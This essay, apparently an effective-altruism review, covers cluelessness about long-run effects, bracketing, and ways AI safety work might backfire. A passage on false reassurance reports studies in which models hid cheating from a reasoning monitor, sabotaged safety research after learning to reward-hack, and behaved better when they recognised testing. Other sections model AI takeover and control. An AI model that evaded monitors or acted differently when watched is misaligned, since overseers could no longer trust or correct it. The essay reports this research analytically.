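If there are more birds, they will eat more insects. Grilo (2026), in *Bird-safe glass may impact arthropods much more than birds*, estimates that a typical bird eats 23,400 insects and similar animals a year. This figure appears to be too low, because it assumes that the average prey animal weighs 0.158 grams, while the range of sizes Grilo describes implies about 0.016 grams. At that weight, a bird would eat about 234,000 a year. If bird-safe glass saved 599 million birds and each lived for another year and a half, they would eat about 210 trillion animals.

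Birds saved by bird-safe glass eat insects, but this may not harm insects overall. An insect that escapes a bird will soon die in some other way, perhaps a worse one. If insects' lives are bad, it may be better for birds to eat them before they breed. Grilo concludes that bird-safe glass could affect insects much more than birds, but has very little idea whether it is good or bad for insects.

### If wild animal welfare is hopeless, is everything else?

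People often cite this kind of complexity as a reason not to work on wild animal welfare. Graham replied in 2025 that this holds wild animal welfare to a stricter standard than other causes. Saving children in Malawi also changes land use and so affects insects. A law that delayed advanced AI would affect them too, by changing mining and farming. If unknown effects on wild animals make bird-safe glass hopeless, they should make global health and AI safety hopeless too.

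Graham addresses people who think that animals matter and who judge actions mainly by their consequences for everyone affected. Graham describes four ways such people deal with effects they can't predict, and argues that none singles out wild animal welfare, provided they use the same one for every cause.

The most common is **spotlighting**, which means judging an intervention only by its effects on a chosen group. Malaria nets look good because they are judged by their effects on people who might get malaria. By the same reasoning, it should be acceptable to judge bird-safe glass by its effects on birds alone. Graham finds it strange to ignore the insects in that case, and knows of no convincing rule for deciding which groups to count.

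A second approach is to start with the effects on everybody and **set aside what one is clueless about**, meaning only the effects whose sign one has no justified view about. Bracketing is a recent attempt to make this precise. For bed nets, one might drop the effects on soil animals and the distant future but keep those on children. One might also have to keep the effects on farmed chickens, since the number of chickens people eat is much easier to predict than the number of nematodes in a field. Global health can therefore look worse under this approach than under spotlighting.

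Others, such as Grilo, **assign precise probabilities** to as many effects as they can, including those on insects. Grilo argues that an effect can't be neglected just because it is uncertain, which is right if one can give it a meaningful probability. Graham worries that tiny changes in the evidence can reverse the result, and a movement that endorsed bird-safe glass one month and opposed it the next would achieve little. A global health charity judged in this way would have the same problem.

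The most cautious approach is to seek **ecologically inert interventions**, which reduce suffering without changing animal populations. Graham's examples include stunning wild-caught fish before slaughter and replacing rat poison with fertility control on islands, where the rats disappear either way. This standard would rule out almost all global health interventions, because saving lives changes how people use land. Pain relief for dying patients might come close to meeting it.

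Even Graham's examples may not be fully inert. Grilo (2026), in *Controlling the fertility of rodents may impact soil ants and termites*, compared the crops needed to make rat poison with those needed for ContraPest, a fertility bait. Getting rid of one rat with the bait instead of poison would use 0.4 square metres less cropland for a year, enough to add or remove at least 4,660 years of life for mites, ants and similar animals. Graham replied that nobody uses ContraPest, partly because rats don't drink it when they can find water, but conceded that fertility control on islands is probably not inert in the strict sense. Cage-free farming has a similar problem, since Grilo estimates that it uses slightly more cropland per egg.

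### Has spotlighting worked?

Graham's argument works against anyone who counts insects when judging bird-safe glass but ignores them when judging nets. It doesn't show that nets and glass are equally well supported. Trials have measured how many children nets save, but nobody knows whether a bird benefits from dying later, so there is more doubt about the glass even with a narrow spotlight. Graham regards the question about birds as an ordinary research problem, much smaller than working out the effects on a whole ecosystem.

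A commenter questioned whether the public would support helping wild animals. Graham replied that 22 cities, including New York and Washington, already have rules on bird-safe glass. Another commenter suspected that those rules came more from concern for conservation than from concern for animal welfare.

*Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, partly defends spotlighting. DiGiovanni feels that helping one group can be right without a view on the total effect, if two conditions hold. The group must be a natural one, not chosen for convenience, and helping it must not have large side effects of unknown sign on others whose fate is about as foreseeable as the group's. Research on killing farmed insects and shrimp humanely seems to meet both conditions. Persuading people to become vegan meets them less well, because it affects land use and wild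 insects. Malaria nets might not meet the second condition for the same reason.

Some people defend spotlighting on the grounds that doctors and governments have focused on the people in front of them for generations, and human health has improved enormously. Graham accepts that this argument may be broadly right for humans, but doubts that it holds for animals, which some of that progress may have harmed.

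The record is better evidence about people than about insects because people can report harm and researchers can look for it. Economists found the apparent harm from cash payments in the Philippines by measuring the children who had missed out on them. Nobody measured insect welfare for most of the period in which human health improved, so the lack of known harm to insects is very weak evidence that there was none.

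## Cluelessness: long-run effects that no one can estimate

Judging an intervention only by its effects on a chosen group leaves out insects and nearly everyone who will ever live. A saved child may have thousands of descendants, and a new law may affect people for centuries. If those effects count as much as present ones, they could outweigh everything a trial can measure. Cluelessness means having no justified view on which of two actions has the better total consequences. It is the strongest ground for the reply that every cause has the same problem, because it applies equally to bed nets, cage-free campaigns and carbon taxes.

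### Helping someone across the road

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that nobody has any idea what the total consequences of an action will be. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler.

Small acts have large effects too. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. Stopping shifts both people's journeys home by a few seconds, which slightly delays other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is a consequence of stopping to help.

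These effects don't fade, because the number of changed lives grows with each generation. They are also unlikely to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total is on average about 8 units from zero after 100 effects, and about 800 after a million. So the chance that stopping to help turns out better overall is close to 50%.

Greaves replies that expected value can still guide the choice. Stopping to help might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. The two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, leaving only the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

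Lenman had rejected the principle behind this reply, that people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no reason to think one more likely than another. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about its colour. The principle gives red a probability of a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten different colours. The old lady's case has an obvious division into two mirror images, though, so the principle seems safe there.

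Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect an action to do good in the long run and reasons to expect it to do harm, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Saving children's lives may enlarge the population, which might speed up technological progress, deplete resources or make governments less stable. Each possibility rests on its own evidence about how societies work, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

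Karnofsky's long-run odds of just over 50% still allow a positive expected value. Under complex cluelessness, there may be no justified figure, including one just over 50%.

### Bed nets, wishes and a range of probabilities

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) represents this predicament with imprecise probabilities. A person accepts every probability that fits the evidence, perhaps everything from 30 to 80%, instead of a single one such as 55%. One option is better than another only if it is at least as good under all of those probabilities and better under some.

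Their main example, adapted from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, compares a charity that provides malaria nets with one that grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving a child is worth 10 units and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if the world's resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability that they run out is 0.3 if the donor chooses wishes and *p* if the donor chooses nets, where *p* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8.

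- Wishes: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
- Nets: 10 + *p* × (−100) + (1 − *p*) × 50 = 60 − 150*p*

The nets are worth 15 if *p* is 0.3 and −60 if it is 0.8. They are better than the wishes if *p* is below 0.36, equally good if it is 0.36, and worse if it is higher.

These figures are deliberately crude, since no donation could raise the chance of depletion by 50 percentage points. A real donation would change the chance only slightly, but the stakes would be far larger, so the same problem could arise.

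Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless another is better. Neither charity is better here, so the donor may choose either. Mogensen reached this conclusion about the two charities in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), even though the nets help children now far more effectively. Making the nets somewhat more effective would not change this. In the example, the same donation would have to save eight children instead of one before nets were better across the whole range.

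### An argument that covers every action

DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, extends this conclusion to all choices. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary that shares its title with Greaves's paper, gives the argument three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner with our evidence, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. It is not enough that a rule of thumb favours it.
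2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and we should not force ourselves to give a precise estimate or a best guess.
3. Our understanding of any two actions is that coarse, partly because some of their possible consequences have never occurred to anyone.

So concern for everyone, everywhere and at all times, never justifies preferring one action to another. DiGiovanni accepts that there are reasons for and against each action, but thinks nobody can tell which are stronger overall. People can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion.

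In June 2026, *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred 2026) invited critiques of the argument and offered up to $50,000 for one that could move the debate. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that the Cluelessness Critiques Competition drew 76 essays. The judges gave smaller prizes to three of them but withheld the large one because none had significantly changed their minds. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who had all written in defence of cluelessness or built theories on it, so the result is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

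### Objections to the ideal reasoner

The winning essay attacks the first premise. Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, supposes that nobody has any idea whether some statement is true, so its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. There are three options:

- Save 100 lives if the statement is true.
- Save 100 lives if it is false.
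- Save one life for certain.

If the probability is 0.5%, the bet on truth saves only half a life on average, so saving one life for certain is better. If it is 99.5%, the same is true of the bet on falsehood. By the first premise, we therefore can't prefer either bet to saving one life for certain. But whenever one bet saves less than one life on average, the other saves more than 99, so saving one life for certain is never the best of the three options. Thornley thinks it would clearly be wrong to choose it.

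Thornley also argues that the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. Suppose we toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. If *p* is now the chance that the statement is true, the expected number of lives saved is

0.5 × 100*p* + 0.5 × 100(1 − *p*) = 50

This is better than saving one life whatever *p* is, so we are justified in preferring at least one option to another.

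Real choices like this are harder to find. Thornley suggested that giving exactly $5 to the wish charity is never the best option, because no amount of reflection could show that it is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. A reader pointed out that being no better than the alternatives is different from being worse, and Thornley conceded that the test fails. Clifton added that being best on one set of probabilities is very weak support for an option. Working for a relatively responsible AI company could be best on one set and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. Thornley's argument weakens the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it gives little help in choosing between real causes.

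Other critics think the conclusion is so implausible that the argument must be flawed. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), written too late for the competition, compares cluelessness with radical scepticism, such as doubting that the outside world exists. If we gave up every belief we couldn't prove to a sceptic, we would have almost none left. DiGiovanni answers that we can't directly perceive which action has the better total consequences, so a belief about this is only as well supported as our beliefs about the consequences. This is a good answer where the distant future is concerned, because nobody has ever observed the total effect of a donation the way we observe tables and chairs.

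### Objections to suspending judgment

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects that under the maximality rule, a single probability assignment can block a conclusion that all the others support. Suppose an action's value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from slightly below zero to a million. Under the rule, the action does not count as better than doing nothing. If a small piece of evidence then moves the bottom of the range slightly above zero, the action becomes strictly better.

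Vinding would rather say that one action can be better than another to some degree, and offers a simple formula as an illustration:

degree = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's)

In the charity example, the nets' range has a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5, while the wishes are worth exactly 6. The degree is −28.5 ÷ 37.5 = −0.76, so the formula clearly favours the wishes. But if *p* can't exceed 0.4, the nets are worth 0 to 15 and the degree is 0.2, which slightly favours the nets. DiGiovanni raises this kind of difficulty in reply to Vinding. If the ends of the range are hopelessly vague, we can't tell where its midpoint lies. The formula makes decisions possible again, but they may depend on an arbitrary choice of range.

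Some critics, including Grilo, reject ranges and think all probabilities should be precise. Others point out that skilled forecasters do better than chance on difficult political questions, so our best guesses about total consequences may also be slightly better than chance. But forecasters can check their predictions against what happened, which nobody can do for the total consequences of giving to charity. DiGiovanni adds that people trying to do the most good keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions, as Grilo did with soil animals.

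### Are we clueless about everything?

A common objection to the third premise is that effects nobody has thought of are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel in expectation, as in the old lady's case. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of these effects doesn't show that they are exactly balanced, and that discovering a new consequence gives us evidence about those we haven't discovered. A commenter, Robi Rahman, responds that we should then simply adjust our estimates in the direction the evidence points. DiGiovanni answers that the evidence points in several directions at once.

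Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, asks where the third premise stops applying. DiGiovanni accepts that we can often trust our best guesses about small, familiar problems, but thinks we can't when we try to promote the good of everyone. Buhler finds it unclear where the line between these cases falls, and argues that we are not totally clueless about every conceivable choice.

If we are clueless, learning more seems the obvious response. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a comment from the same week, doubts that even trying to become less clueless is no better than acting at random. DiGiovanni had suggested that study might draw a person's attention to a worse intervention than the one they would otherwise have chosen. That is possible, but it seems a weak reason to think learning is no better than doing nothing. When a reader asked whether people are always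 clueless, DiGiovanni answered that they "probably" are at present, about how any two actions compare, but might not be with much more evidence.

### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Kollin and colleagues developed two versions of bracketing, which ignores the effects we are clueless about. In the bottom-up version, we ask which option is better for each person or group affected, set aside those for whom there is no answer, and add up the effects on the rest. The child at risk of malaria gains 10 units from the nets, and the ill child gains 1 from the wish. If we set future generations aside, the nets are better by 9 units.

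This result doesn't quite follow from the paper's own figures. The chance of depletion is never lower with nets than with wishes, so wishes are at least as good for future generations whichever probability is used, and there is no reason to set those generations aside. The intended result does follow if *p* can also be lower than 0.3, say 0.2, because nets might then either help or harm future generations.

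The bottom-up version can also recommend an option that does less good whatever happens. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Bob or Cat, depending on an event whose probability could be anything. The other gives Ann nothing but gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cat would have got nothing under the first. The first option always totals 11 units and the second always totals 20. But we can't say which option is better for Bob or for Cat, so we set them both aside and choose the first option because it is better for Ann.

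Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, in which we look for the largest groups for whom one option is clearly better and act only if those groups don't conflict. Ann, Bob and Cat together form such a group, so we choose the option with the total of 20. In the charity example with the wider range, the largest such group is the two children, so we still choose the nets.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second prize, defends the bottom-up version by arguing that our reasons to help come from individuals. Ann can complain if we choose the second option, while neither Bob nor Cat has grounds to complain if we choose the first. DiGiovanni found this partly persuasive. But the argument is hard to accept if Bob and Cat would both rather share a guaranteed 20 units than a guaranteed 10.

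### Choices that go round in a circle

Both versions can produce rankings with no best option. In this example from Kollin and colleagues, the probability of the event could again be anything:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 if the event happens | Person 2 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We can't say whether A or B is better for person 2, so we consider only person 1 and choose A. For the same reason, we choose B over C. But C is better than A for person 2 whatever happens, and person 2 gains more than person 1 loses, so we choose C over A.

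Someone who followed these rankings one at a time could pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B and a third to get A back. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole plans. They first discard any plan that would at some point require an option with clearly worse total consequences, then apply bracketing to the plans that remain. They are not confident that this is the best solution, and suspect it may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful information.

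### Whose welfare should we group together?

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours causes whose benefits come soon, because we are usually more clueless about the distant future. In an earlier paper, Greaves and William MacAskill doubted that uncertainty could undermine the case for helping future generations. They thought that no reasonable range of estimates for spending $100 on reducing risks from AI would include a figure as low as 0.001 lives saved on average. Kollin and colleagues find this far too confident. We may be sure that human extinction would be bad without knowing which actions make it less likely. For instance, research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon, and cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence.

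Whether bracketing favours nets depends on how we group the beneficiaries. Grouping them by person causes a problem, because almost any action changes who will be born. The happy people who will exist only if we buy nets are a reason to buy nets, and those who will exist only if we don't buy nets are a reason not to. If we count both, the top-down version of bracketing gives no answer.

Grouping by place and time avoids this problem, since we can compare what happens in the same region under either option. But regions of space and time don't seem to matter in themselves. *Impartial Partially* would still group by person and accept that the method sometimes gives no answer. DiGiovanni and Clifton suspect that the best-justified version of bracketing will not tell us what to do in practice.

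### How the reply fares

If we are clueless about the total consequences of everything, the unknown long-run effects of AI safety work are no reason to favour another cause, such as malaria nets. But people who chose AI safety to improve the long-run future lose their main reason for choosing it. One person who now works on animal welfare said they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety if they had not read DiGiovanni's work.

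If bracketing works, effects on the distant future mostly drop out, and the causes can again be distinguished by their nearer-term effects. The harm to farmed chickens may still count against nets. AI safety work can still qualify, since a disaster in the next few decades would harm people who are already alive. Defenders of AI safety work would then have to show that it makes such a disaster less likely, while defenders of nets can cite trials that counted how many children survived.

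## How AI safety work could do harm

Nobody can run a trial that counts the AI disasters a project has prevented, so most claims about harm from AI safety work rest on argument. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), posted on the EA Forum in June, lists eight possible harms. Schmied puts the chance that the field has done good so far at about 60%, but would readily change that figure.

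The post opens with Karnofsky's remark to 80,000 Hours that the long-run odds of doing good are "worse than 51/49", meaning closer to 50/50. He still recommends the work, because those odds may be worth taking when the event at stake could be the most important in human history.

Schmied supports the eight entries with reasoning and other people's remarks, not measurements. Experiments can test a few of the entries, such as whether a training method hides bad behaviour instead of removing it. Claims about who will hold power in a thousand years, or whether AI systems can suffer, are supported only by argument.

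### Safer models can also be more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI do what people want, and it also made models much more useful. In a 2022 study by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the field.

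Ouyang's study measured how useful RLHF made models, not how much RLHF sped up AI development. Companies had a strong commercial reason to find a way to make models follow instructions, so without RLHF, another method might soon have appeared. Schmied notes that people now have the same worry about research on how models work internally and on testing what they can do.

People worried about AI safety helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* cites the millions of dollars that the foundation Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI while OpenAI was a nonprofit. The grant may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce, but nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed without it.

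In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky estimated that if everyone who shared his worries left AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. If so, these people do little to speed up AI today. The estimate is weaker evidence of their effect when DeepMind and OpenAI began, because the field was far smaller then. Karnofsky also has a conflict of interest, since he works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders.

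### Would solving obvious problems bring danger closer?

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives a more general reason why successful safety research might do harm. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system while it looks unsolved, such as a model helping people build biological weapons. An illegible problem is obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may release the system anyway. Many of Dai's examples are philosophical, including whether AI systems will be good at philosophy (*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, 2025). Solving legible problems could therefore lead to earlier release while illegible ones remain unsolved.

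The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders hold back a powerful AI system while a legible problem looks unsolved.
2. Solving that problem removes their reason to wait, so they release the system sooner.
3. Researchers then have less time to solve the illegible problems.
4. If an illegible problem could cause a catastrophe, solving the legible one may do more harm than good.

Suppose, with invented figures, that leaders won't release an AI system until a legible problem is solved, which would take eight years, or five with extra research. Suppose also that an illegible problem would cause a disaster if left unsolved, and that each year there is a 10% chance that someone solves it. The extra research then raises the chance that the illegible problem is still unsolved at release from 43% to 59%.

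Dai discusses a reply, based on the views of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that some legible problems are prerequisites for less legible ones, so researchers may have to learn to control today's models before they can control much more capable ones. Dai doubts that the less legible problems depend so closely on the legible ones, and would ask Christiano whether some even less legible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on.

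Several readers questioned whether leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". In the example, suppose that leaders who did not wait would release the system after five years with both problems unsolved, and that disaster would certainly follow. The extra research would then reduce the chance of disaster from 100% to 59%. Overall, the research does harm only if the chance that leaders would have waited is above about 72%. This threshold is lower if the legible problem is less deadly.

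Dai answered that the argument can be restricted to problems that would delay a release. This restriction makes the argument harder to refute, but the argument then applies to fewer problems, and it is difficult to know in advance which ones.

Dai advises researchers to make illegible problems legible, which would be almost as good as solving them. Dai says researchers who succeed should then move on, because solving the newly legible problem would hasten release. Another reader objected that leaders usually come to understand a problem gradually, and that researchers' work on it may help them do so.

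At least one person has said the argument slightly reduced how much they cared about preventing AI from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If Dai is wrong about how leaders behave, that change is itself a harm.

### False reassurance

Schmied also worries about "safety-washing", in which weak or misleading research makes a company's products look safer than they are. Even honest researchers can create this false sense of security, because some safety methods can train a model in ways that hide a problem.

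In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training meant to stop a model from cheating could make the cheating harder to detect. They studied models that write out their reasoning before they act, and used a second model to read that reasoning and catch cheating on programming tasks. They then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it stopped mentioning the intention but often cheated anyway.

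In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks on its own, so anyone who tested it only in conversation would have thought the training had worked. The team also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being bad.

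A third study was more encouraging. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained a model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and models behaved better when they recognised this, so the true improvement may be smaller.

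These experiments show that safety training can backfire or seem to work better than it does, though the researchers caught the problem before relying on the method. None of the experiments tested whether reassuring results make company leaders less careful, which is how a misleading test would lead to disaster.

Schmied left some possible harms off the main list because they seemed implausible. One is that models trained on stories about dangerous AI learn to behave that way. An experiment published by Cameron Tice and colleagues in January 2026 suggests that this possibility deserves more attention. They trained small language models from scratch and found that extra text about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often. Extra text about well-behaved AI cut the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.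 Safety researchers write much of the world's text about misbehaving AI, but they can also write about well-behaved AI.

### Less careful rivals and political opponents

If careful AI companies slow down, less careful ones may take their place, much as a carbon price can move steelmaking abroad. Suppose careful companies do 100 fewer units of AI development, each carrying one unit of risk, and less careful companies do 80 more, each 50% riskier. The slowdown then removes 100 units of risk but adds 120, so total risk rises. If the less careful companies do only 50 more units, they add 75 units of risk, and total risk falls.

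Karnofsky thinks rivals would replace much of the lost work. He doesn't think all AI companies wish they could slow down together, because some of their leaders don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them. He expects those leaders would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to hire. He would like AI to develop more slowly, but thinks it would do more harm than good if everyone who shares his concerns withdrew.

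Schmied finds the worry less convincing than it used to be, partly because Anthropic has taken the lead. That suggests a company concerned about safety can compete, but it does not show that such a company could slow down and stay ahead.

Campaigning for regulation can do harm if it leads to a badly designed law or turns people against the cause. Karnofsky said he had heard many stories of people who did good safety work but annoyed someone important. A commenter on Schmied's post raised the more extreme possibility that someone convinced of imminent doom might turn to violence.

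In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Safety campaigners may have provoked some of this opposition, but industries usually lobby against regulation that would cost them money. Measuring the backlash would require knowing how much these donors would have spent if the campaigners had kept quiet.

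### AI systems and animals

AI systems may be moral patients, meaning that their welfare matters for its own sake, but much safety work treats them only as a danger. AI control, for example, aims to get useful work from models that may be working against their developers by closely monitoring and restricting them. If the models can suffer, such methods might harm enormous numbers of them. Schmied adds that controlling AI systems could create an adversarial relationship with them even if they feel nothing.

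Some safety work tries to reduce this side effect. Karnofsky's list of promising projects includes learning what models prefer and letting them leave conversations. But work on behalf of AI systems has an uncertain sign too. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) points out that campaigning for AI welfare might prevent an atrocity, or might create so much sympathy for dangerous systems that people fail to control them.

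Animals are another group that AI safety work affects without meaning to. In a 2026 essay, Buhler challenges the assumption that preventing human extinction is good for them. The argument has three steps:

1. Without people in charge, animal farming would almost certainly end. Preventing an AI takeover therefore adds to the suffering of farmed animals, at least until people give up farming them.
2. So it is good for animals overall only if it also makes wild animals better off, and by more than it harms farmed ones.
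3. Nobody has a good reason to expect both.

People have suggested that humans might benefit wild animals by deliberately reducing suffering in nature, or by continuing to destroy habitats, which would help if most wild animals have lives not worth living. One writer put the chance of a benefit at about 65%, but Buhler sees no reason to prefer that figure to 37%, which would reverse the conclusion.

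Wild animals far outnumber farmed animals, but Buhler argues that this doesn't make any benefit to them larger, because the size of the benefit depends on how many animals people would actually help, and by how much. Human extinction would end nearly all farmed animal suffering, but even well-meaning people would probably relieve only a small part of the suffering in nature.

The harm to farmed animals alone could be large. With the middle moral weights used earlier for the meat-eater problem, farmed animals lose about 0.90 units a year for each person alive, while the average person gains 0.88. If those figures stayed the same and only these two groups counted, preventing human extinction would be close to neutral. Much lower weights for animals, or an early end to factory farming, would make it clearly good.

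Buhler claims only that we can't assume AI safety work benefits animals, not that it harms them overall or that people should stop doing it. The claim relies on farmed animals having bad lives, and it leaves out AI systems that might suffer. Someone could still support AI safety for the sake of people, or combine it with work for animals, though Buhler doubts that anyone knows how much work for animals would offset the possible harm.

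### Who ends up in control?

The long-run effects of AI safety work depend partly on who gains power from it. In a November 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how such work might backfire, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that a few AI companies are easier to regulate than many and can more easily agree to be careful. But if those companies succeed, she said, a very small group of people will control an extremely powerful technology, and history suggests this would go badly for everyone else.

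While interviewing Toner, Wiblin said that well-informed people put the chance of catastrophically losing control of AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose a policy that limits advanced AI to a few companies halves that chance, but adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a small group seizes power. If both outcomes are equally bad, the policy does net good if the chance of losing control was above 10% to begin with, and net harm if it was below. People at opposite ends of Wiblin's range would therefore disagree about whether the policy is good or harmful overall, even if they agreed on the size of both effects.

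Technical research involves the same trade-off. A method that makes AI systems reliably obedient would also help a dictator who controls them. Karnofsky thinks rule by the wrong person could be worse than rule by AI, because a human might be more likely to inflict suffering deliberately. He also warns against assuming it is safe to give governments new powers and let them decide later how to use them, since nobody knows who will be in office by then.

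Safety work might also protect a future that turns out to be bad. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* raises the possibility that humanity will spread factory farming to other planets. Schmied replies that AI systems that replaced us would probably spread through space too. The comparison is then between a future run by people and one run by AI, and there is very little evidence about how good either would be.

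### Two attempts at numbers

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a model for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, such as how long humanity might survive. The model draws a value from each range at random, calculates the result and repeats this 150,000 times.

A forum user who listed the default settings for a very large AI safety project reported that it had a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, there was a 70% chance that it would help and a 30% chance that it would do harm. That gives a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm. The user also reported that a harmful effect would be 30% as large as a helpful one. If a helpful project reduces the risk of extinction by 1 unit, the average reduction is

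0.0189 × 1 − 0.0081 × 0.3 = 0.016 units

So these settings, which are only placeholders, already assume that the project is good on average.

When Rethink Priorities allowed for a very long future, the average value of projects to prevent extinction swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 samples to the next. The project made no difference to whether humanity survived in nearly all the samples, but in a few it saved or destroyed a civilisation that would have spread across the galaxy. One such sample can outweigh all the others, so the average is negative if that sample is harmful.

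The average stabilized after billions of samples, so the swings show how unpredictable a single project is, not that its expected value is unknowable. A more serious problem is that the model treats its uncertain quantities as independent. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, their expected value could be "massively negative".

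Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, published by Rethink Priorities, examines how the comparison changes for donors who particularly dislike achieving nothing or doing harm. In the table, a score of 5 means at least 100,000 units of good per $1,000, and −5 means at least that many units of harm. The units differ between columns, so scores can only be compared within a column.

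| Project | No risk aversion | Moderate risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier extinction project, long-lasting effects | 5 | −5 |
| Safer extinction project, long-lasting effects | 4 | −3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 |

The negative scores reflect the extra weight that a cautious donor puts on bad outcomes. Duffy does not expect the extinction projects to do harm, since the riskier one has the highest average value of all. A donor need not be extremely cautious to reject them. Someone indifferent to risk would give up saving 10 people for certain for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. On one of Duffy's measures, someone who insisted on at least a 3% chance would not fund any of the extinction projects.

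DiGiovanni's model of AI control allows for doubt about the average itself. It divides the future into four possibilities, multiplies the value of each by the change in its probability, and adds the results. In the two cases below, AI control work is equally effective at preventing an AI takeover.

| Who shapes the future | Change in probability | Value, case 1 | Value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
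| AI systems that have taken over | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairly benevolent people | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Fairly malevolent people | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total effect** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The only difference is how good a future run by benevolent people would be. The total is positive if that future is worth more than 1.42, which is about twice the value of a future run by AI. DiGiovanni thinks the future run by people could be worth less than the one run by AI, for instance if people turned out to be unusually stubborn about philosophy.

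In another pair of cases, AI control reduces the chance of a takeover by 0.2 percentage points. This does good if all of that probability shifts to outcomes in which benevolent people are in control, but harm if four fifths of it shifts to "anything else", such as a war between great powers that prevents anyone from settling space.

DiGiovanni says the figures come "out of thin air", and that this is the point, because nobody can justify narrower ranges. Taking the midpoint of every range gives a total of about +0.002, which means the work does slightly more good than harm. DiGiovanni rejects such averaging, as in the reply to Vinding. But ranges wide enough to include everything nobody can rule out will nearly always include some harm, whatever the project. DiGiovanni invites readers to try the exercise on their favoured intervention, and expects similar problems.

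## Detecting and correcting interventions that do harm

Sign uncertainty matters less if someone will notice the harm and stop it. A critic of AI safety work can therefore accept that malaria nets and carbon taxes have uncertain signs and still deny that every cause has the same problem. The argument has three premises:

1. Harm from health and climate programmes shows up quickly.
2. People then correct it.
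3. Nobody can see harm from AI safety work until it is too late.

Whether these premises are true depends on four questions about each intervention:

- How soon does the harm appear?
- Can anyone trace it to the intervention?
- Do people with the power to act do so?
- Can they undo the harm?

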